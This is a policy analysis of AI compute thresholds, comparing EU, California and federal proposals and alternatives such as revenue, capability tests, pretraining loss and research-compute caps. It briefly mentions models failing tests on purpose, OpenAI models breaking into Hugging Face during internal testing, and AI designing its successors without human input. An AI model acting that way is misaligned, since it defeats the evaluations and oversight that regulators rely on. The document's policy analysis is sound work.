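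Anthropic's disclosure fits this argument. The Claude models below 10^26 came from a company with an enormous supply of chips, which it used for experiments as well as for training the models it released. McCandlish said that compute remains an important foundation of AI research, but he objected to judging a model by the size of one training run. A company can run thousands of small experiments to find a more efficient method and then use it in a modest final run, and only the final run counts towards the model's compute total.

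The same disclosure is more worrying for governments that hope to control AI by monitoring large data centres. backslashN, who started the forum thread, fears that an unmonitored group of chips could soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If they appear only in models like Fable, a developer would still need around 10^26 FLOP even with the new methods. That would take 10,000 H100 chips about ten months at 40 percent of peak speed. A project that large is hard to hide, but each further halving of the compute requirement would make hiding it easier.

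For reporting laws, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would undo about 2.2 years of drift at the 2024 rate. But the laws would then cover models they don't need to, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 has about three times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26. Further drift would also cancel the reduction in another 2.2 years, or sooner if progress has accelerated.

A second test could cover capable models that fall below a compute threshold. The EU already has such a test, under which the Commission can designate smaller models, but the Commission has to notice them first. An incident may draw its attention, so a duty to report incidents is most useful when it also applies to models below the threshold.

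## Attempts to revise or replace the compute thresholds, 2025 to 2026

European governments have pressed the EU to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while American proposals would replace the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a lower number or a different measure. Some of these efforts would do much more than change the number, but none appears to have changed a compute threshold by early December 2026.

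### The EU's unused power

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. In July 2025, days before the duties for models with systemic risk took effect, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption that a model above it is dangerous. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September.

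More than eight months after that report, the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and governments had called for an update and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. He called the issue a test of how well the Act can combine adaptability with legal predictability, since companies have planned around the existing number.

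Raising the threshold and making rebuttal easier would both reduce over-inclusion. A higher threshold would exempt every model between the old number and the new one, including any dangerous ones, whereas a rebuttal exempts one model at a time, after officials have looked at the evidence. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A fuller procedure would take staff time, though perhaps not an impossible amount. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 32 new models cross 10^25 in 2026. If providers contested half of them, the Commission would decide a case about every three weeks.

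Meanwhile, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends other parts of the AI Act. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and simplifies paperwork for smaller firms. Its main changes do not include the compute threshold. According to the recitals, late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This was a problem for high-risk systems rather than for the largest models.

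The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from this simplification effort because it could change the number by itself through a delegated act. The full legislative procedure took about eight months from proposal to law, and in roughly the same time the quicker route had not produced even a commitment. A delegated act lets the Commission avoid a vote on a new law, but it doesn't create a deadline or settle whether to raise or lower the number.

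The threshold appears to have stayed at 10^25 since April. The Commission does not seem to have designated any model below it, although its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. A delegated act adopted in December could change the threshold in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has been studying how to classify general-purpose models, including by what they can do as well as by training compute. The Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators to the threshold as well as change the number, and this research could help with both. Tests of models on both sides of 10^25 would show what the Commission would give up by raising the threshold. If models between 10^25 and 10^26 turned out to be no more dangerous than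 smaller ones, France and Germany would have a good case for raising it.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of those models advanced the frontier, which makes that result less likely. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the Commission would have to designate such models one by one to keep them under the stricter rules. It has apparently not yet used that power.

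### California's reviews

The California Department of Technology must complete its first yearly review of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but it accepted public comments only until the end of May 2026. That was about eight weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The department can still consider both events, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence, but commenters could not have discussed them. Much of the evidence may therefore be half a year old when legislators receive the recommendations, which is a weakness of yearly reviews in a fast-moving field.

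A broader review came out first. Governor Newsom had commissioned it by executive order, and California's Government Operations Agency published it as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor, the state should set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would give every AI company some safety duties, whether or not it trains a model above the 10^26 threshold.

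*California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A universal standard would cover these models, but the state could hardly ask a ten-person start-up to do what it asks of OpenAI. The standard would have to be either light enough for everyone or stricter for more dangerous models, and in the second case officials would still need a way to tell which models those are.

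The report also recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This would be much stricter than anything in SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

These recommendations are not binding until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has said he will start working with legislators that month to implement the report. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, rather than the following January, only if two-thirds of each house votes for it.

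Senator Josh Becker introduced the first bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December, the opening day of the new session. Attorney General Rob Bonta is among its sponsors. The bill would limit how much computation the largest developers can use to build more capable systems. Committees normally can't consider a bill until about a month after its introduction, so the text may change a good deal.

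### Coverage in the federal bills

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table is based mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Whom or what it covers | Who would test models | Strongest power |
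|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised November 2026) | Frontier developers, with duties that varied by company size in the July version | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Advanced models before release | Independent organisations | Requiring government approval for each release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, discussion draft) | Frontier models before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Blocking release, setting safety standards and limiting the growth of capabilities |

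Size was central to the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Franklin as saying that it focused only on a handful of companies. That version would also have replaced a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones. Lori Trahan's revision instead makes the federal rules a minimum, so California's threshold would still matter even if her bill passed.

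The debate over the three proposals has mostly been about who tests the models and who can stop them. The question of which models they cover deserves as much attention, because the new powers would apply only to those models. For example, if Congress used the states' 10^26 threshold in the SAFE AI Act, the government's evaluators would have no legal right to test most of the Claude models of 2026.

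The SAFE AI proposal covers internal use, which is an advantage in cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the models involved were still in internal testing. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, although emergency powers would start almost at once. If algorithmic progress continues at a factor of 2.5 a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach on the day the bill becomes law would take about 2.5 × 10^25 by the time most of the duties begin. The bill's definition of a frontier model, at least, would therefore need to adapt. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

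A federal definition could also influence the states, since California's yearly review has to follow any federal definition that fits SB 53's purposes. A well-chosen federal number would give the states a common threshold to adopt, but the same provision would encourage California to copy a badly chosen one.

### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft set the compute threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the states' figure. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,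 Sacks Warns*, 2026).

His word "eventually" has some support. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the rate Epoch AI reports, a 10^25 FLOP training run that cost about $7 million in 2024 will cost about $640,000 in 2030, which a small company could raise in its first round of funding. A threshold based on compute alone would no longer distinguish the industry's leaders.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, because most software companies don't train large models from scratch. They pay for access to someone else's model or fine-tune a published one. SB 53 leaves such companies out, because a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A start-up that uses 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune a very large open model is therefore not covered. A federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could use the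 same wording.

Legislators can exempt the remaining small developers with a company-size test. Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers, and in 2025 the company had suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment. A start-up that trained a 10^25 model for $640,000 would be far below either figure. With such a test, lowering the compute threshold mainly adds models from companies that are already large and can best afford the duties.

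The size test meets the objection about small firms, but it also means the law will not cover a small company that cheaply trains a dangerous model, even if the model is above the compute threshold. No compute threshold can satisfy both Sacks's concern about burdens on start-ups and California's concern about dangerous models from small companies. Light duties for small developers, such as reporting serious incidents, would be a reasonable compromise.

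Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also criticised the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates protested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The advocates thought the draft would require too little of the companies it covered, whereas Sacks thought it covered too many. Both criticisms can be correct, because lowering a threshold makes a law cover more companies without making its duties any stronger.

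### Four substitutes for training compute

Other proposals would replace training compute with another measure or add one alongside it. These measures are also proxies, so each raises the same questions about who measures it, how companies could game it and how quickly it would go out of date.

| Measure | Who measures it | How a company could game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or spending | The company's accountants and auditors | Moving sales or research to a partner | A dollar buys more capability every year |
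| Capability tests | The developer, outside testers or the government | Training for the test, or failing it on purpose | Tests become too easy |
| Pretraining loss | The developer, on text a regulator could supply | Moving effort to later stages of training | Loss says less about ability as later stages grow |
| Share of compute spent on research | The developer, with outside checks | Labelling research as something else | The permitted research grows with the company |

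### Revenue and research spending

Revenue and spending are easy to check because large companies already have auditors and know roughly what they will earn or spend before they begin to train a model. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. Legally separate partners are harder to deal with. One company might do the research while another sells the product, and a sale through a partner can count as the developer's revenue in full or only in part.

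A developer may build a powerful model long before it earns much revenue, so legislators could add other financial measures. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 AI employees. It also lists training with more than 10^26 FLOP, which a commission could adjust, and has a separate requirement about what the developer's systems can do. Some of these measures are less stable than others. For example, a change in investor sentiment can push a company's valuation past $10 billion without any change in its models.

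Research spending is probably the best financial measure for identifying frontier developers. It includes experiments and failed runs, which a count of compute in the final training run leaves out. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental price, $500 million buys about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. A company spending that much on experiments would be covered even if none of its released models had reached 10^26 FLOP. This partly addresses the complaint by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the size of one training run is a poor way to judge a model.

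As a proxy for danger, however, a fixed amount of spending goes out of date faster than a fixed amount of compute. Suppose a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year and better methods get 2.5 times as much ability out of each operation. The combined factor is

1.49 × 2.5 ≈ 3.7 a year

By the drift formula, a spending threshold is off by a factor of ten after about 1.7 years, compared with 2.5 years for a compute threshold. After three years, a company just below the spending threshold could buy the equivalent of about 50 times as much training as at the start. Inflation, the usual reason for adjusting a dollar figure, has a very small effect by comparison.

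This is less of a problem if the financial test is meant to decide who can afford safety duties. A company with $500 million to spend on research can pay for auditors regardless of the price of computation. Financial tests therefore work well for distributing the burden, but regulators also need another test to identify dangerous models.

### Capability tests

Testing a model is the most direct way to find out whether it can do something dangerous. Tests also catch capable models whether their abilities come from larger training runs, better algorithms, reinforcement learning or distillation. But a law has to say which models need testing before anyone knows the results, so capability tests usually need a first filter that is easy to apply. California's November report proposes shortening the wait for results by requiring independent tests throughout training, development and deployment,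 instead of only before a release.

The choice of tester matters because test results are easy to influence. A developer can make a model look more capable by training it on similar questions, or safer by not drawing out its full ability. A test also shows only what the testers got the model to do, and someone else may get more from it with better tools or more computation per answer. Evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could watch how developers prepare a model and see the results of internal tests. Outside organisations hired for a single test would see less, though they may be more independent if the developer doesn't choose or pay them.

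Tests go out of date in a different way from compute thresholds. A general benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score close to 100 percent. A test tied to a particular harm can last longer. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a well-defended server without help stays meaningful however little compute the next model needs, although testers still have to update the server as defences improve.

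Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would go beyond passing or failing models by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. To enforce a limit on growth, regulators need a scale on which equal steps represent comparable gains, and ordinary test scores don't provide one.

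Suppose a rule allowed a model's score to rise by at most ten percentage points a year. If one developer's model improved from 40 to 60 percent in a year, it would break the rule, although its failures would fall by only a third. Another model could improve from 90 to 95 percent within the rule, although its failures would fall by half. The second improvement could matter more, because an agent that has to complete many steps in a row needs a low failure rate. Regulators could use a better scale than raw percentages, but their choice of scale would determine which kinds of progress the rule slowed.

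### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss to measure the pace of AI development. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens that actually came next, its loss over n tokens is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Better models have lower losses, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

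Loss has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it reflects algorithmic progress. A better training method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same. A regulator could also check the loss without learning how the developer trained the model. It could keep a collection of text secret, have the developer run the model on it under supervision, and record the loss. The text would have to be secret because a model that had seen it in training would have a misleadingly low loss.

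The regulator would have to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a loss of 1.6 and its tokens average three. The second looks better per token, but its loss per character is 0.53 against 0.50 for the first, so it is the worse predictor. The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its published losses on its own code, which would be an odd standard for a model designed for biology.

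A limit based on loss would also require regulators to choose a sensible pace of decline. If they had capped the decline at the pace Cotra and Denain found before the acceleration of February 2026, OpenAI would have used up a year's allowance in a little over seven weeks. Whether that cap would have been useful or arbitrary depends on how closely loss is related to danger.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning makes the relationship between loss and capability too weak. In his strongest example, a loss threshold could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its o3 model, even though o3 was more capable.

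Kaplan's example is a good reason not to use loss as the only limit. Loss would also become a worse measure once the limit was in force, because developers would have a reason to shift spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning. His objection is weaker against using loss as a warning sign. Regulators would know from a sudden fall in loss that methods had improved, even if compute had barely changed, and could then lower a compute threshold or test the new models sooner.

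### Limits on research compute

Senator Becker's bill would regulate how a company divides its computing power instead of how much goes into one model. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish independently verified monthly reports on how much compute they use for reducing risks, for research and development, and for serving customers. The bill would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and would have the state's emergency services office adjust the caps every quarter. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls the caps "speed limits", and like road speed limits they would set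 a legal maximum.

When AI agents write code or run experiments for a laboratory, much of the computation is inference, which no existing threshold counts. A limit on research compute could include that inference, along with the small experiments through which developers find better methods. It is therefore better suited to slowing recursive self-improvement than a limit on any single training run.

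The hard part is deciding what counts as research. A cloud company or an inspector can measure a developer's total computation, but the purpose of each operation is much harder to determine. The same model may answer a customer's question and help an employee design the next model. Work that a developer reports as customer service might also produce conversations that it uses as training data for research. Verifiers would need access to the developer's internal records, and probably to its staff.

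A limit on the share also becomes looser as a company grows. Suppose a developer may spend half its computing power on research and its total grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, the rate that Epoch AI found for the world's AI chips. To keep the developer's research compute constant, the state would have to lower the cap every quarter:

| Time | Cap needed to hold research compute constant |
|---|---|
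| Start | 50% |
| After 3 months | 37% |
| After 6 months | 28% |
| After 9 months | 20% |
| After 12 months | 15% |

If officials also wanted to offset algorithmic progress at a factor of 2.5 a year, they would have to reduce the cap to about 6 percent of its starting level by the end of the year. Quarterly adjustment is therefore necessary, but it would also give companies a reason to lobby the state four times a year, because they have a great deal of money at stake in where the cap is set.

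A cap set as a share of a developer's chips also treats large and small developers differently. Under a cap of 30 percent, a company with a million chips could use 300,000 for research, while a rival with 100,000 could use only 30,000. The larger company would keep its tenfold lead and could increase its research by adding chips for customers, or by adding idle chips if the law counted them in the total. An absolute cap on research compute would avoid this problem, but it would bind the largest developers first and probably meet more resistance from them.

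Restricting the bill to five laboratories limits the burden on the rest of the industry, however fast the industry grows. But the sixth laboratory would be exempt, even if it was only slightly behind the fifth. The state would also have to define "fastest-moving", so it would still face the problem of measuring growth in capability.

### Why Europe is pressed to go up and America down

The EU set its compute threshold at 10^25 and the American states set theirs at 10^26, so they face different complaints. The EU's threshold covers more models and imposes heavy duties on providers of any size, which gives France and Germany reason to worry that it covers too many. In the states, some of the most capable models now fall below the threshold. Lowering it would cover those models without adding much work for small firms, because most of the stricter duties already apply only to companies with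 more than $500 million in revenue.

If the EU raised its threshold too far, the Commission could still designate a dangerous model that fell below it. In California, New York and Illinois, covering such a model would require new legislation. An EU regulator could therefore reasonably accept a higher threshold than a California regulator could.

But the two sets of demands can't both succeed completely for the same reason. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is now above the threshold in the EU and below it in California. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 and the states lowered theirs to 10^25, the same model would be below the threshold in the EU and above it in California. That outcome would make sense only if the EU used its designation power and the American laws kept their company-size tests.

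The EU could also answer the French and German complaint without raising the threshold. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act already extend simpler paperwork for high-risk systems from small companies to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the usual definition. Legislators could do the same for the duties on large AI models, with lighter reporting for smaller providers but the same safety tests for dangerous models. This would probably require another amendment to the Act, because the Commission could not do it by changing the threshold alone.
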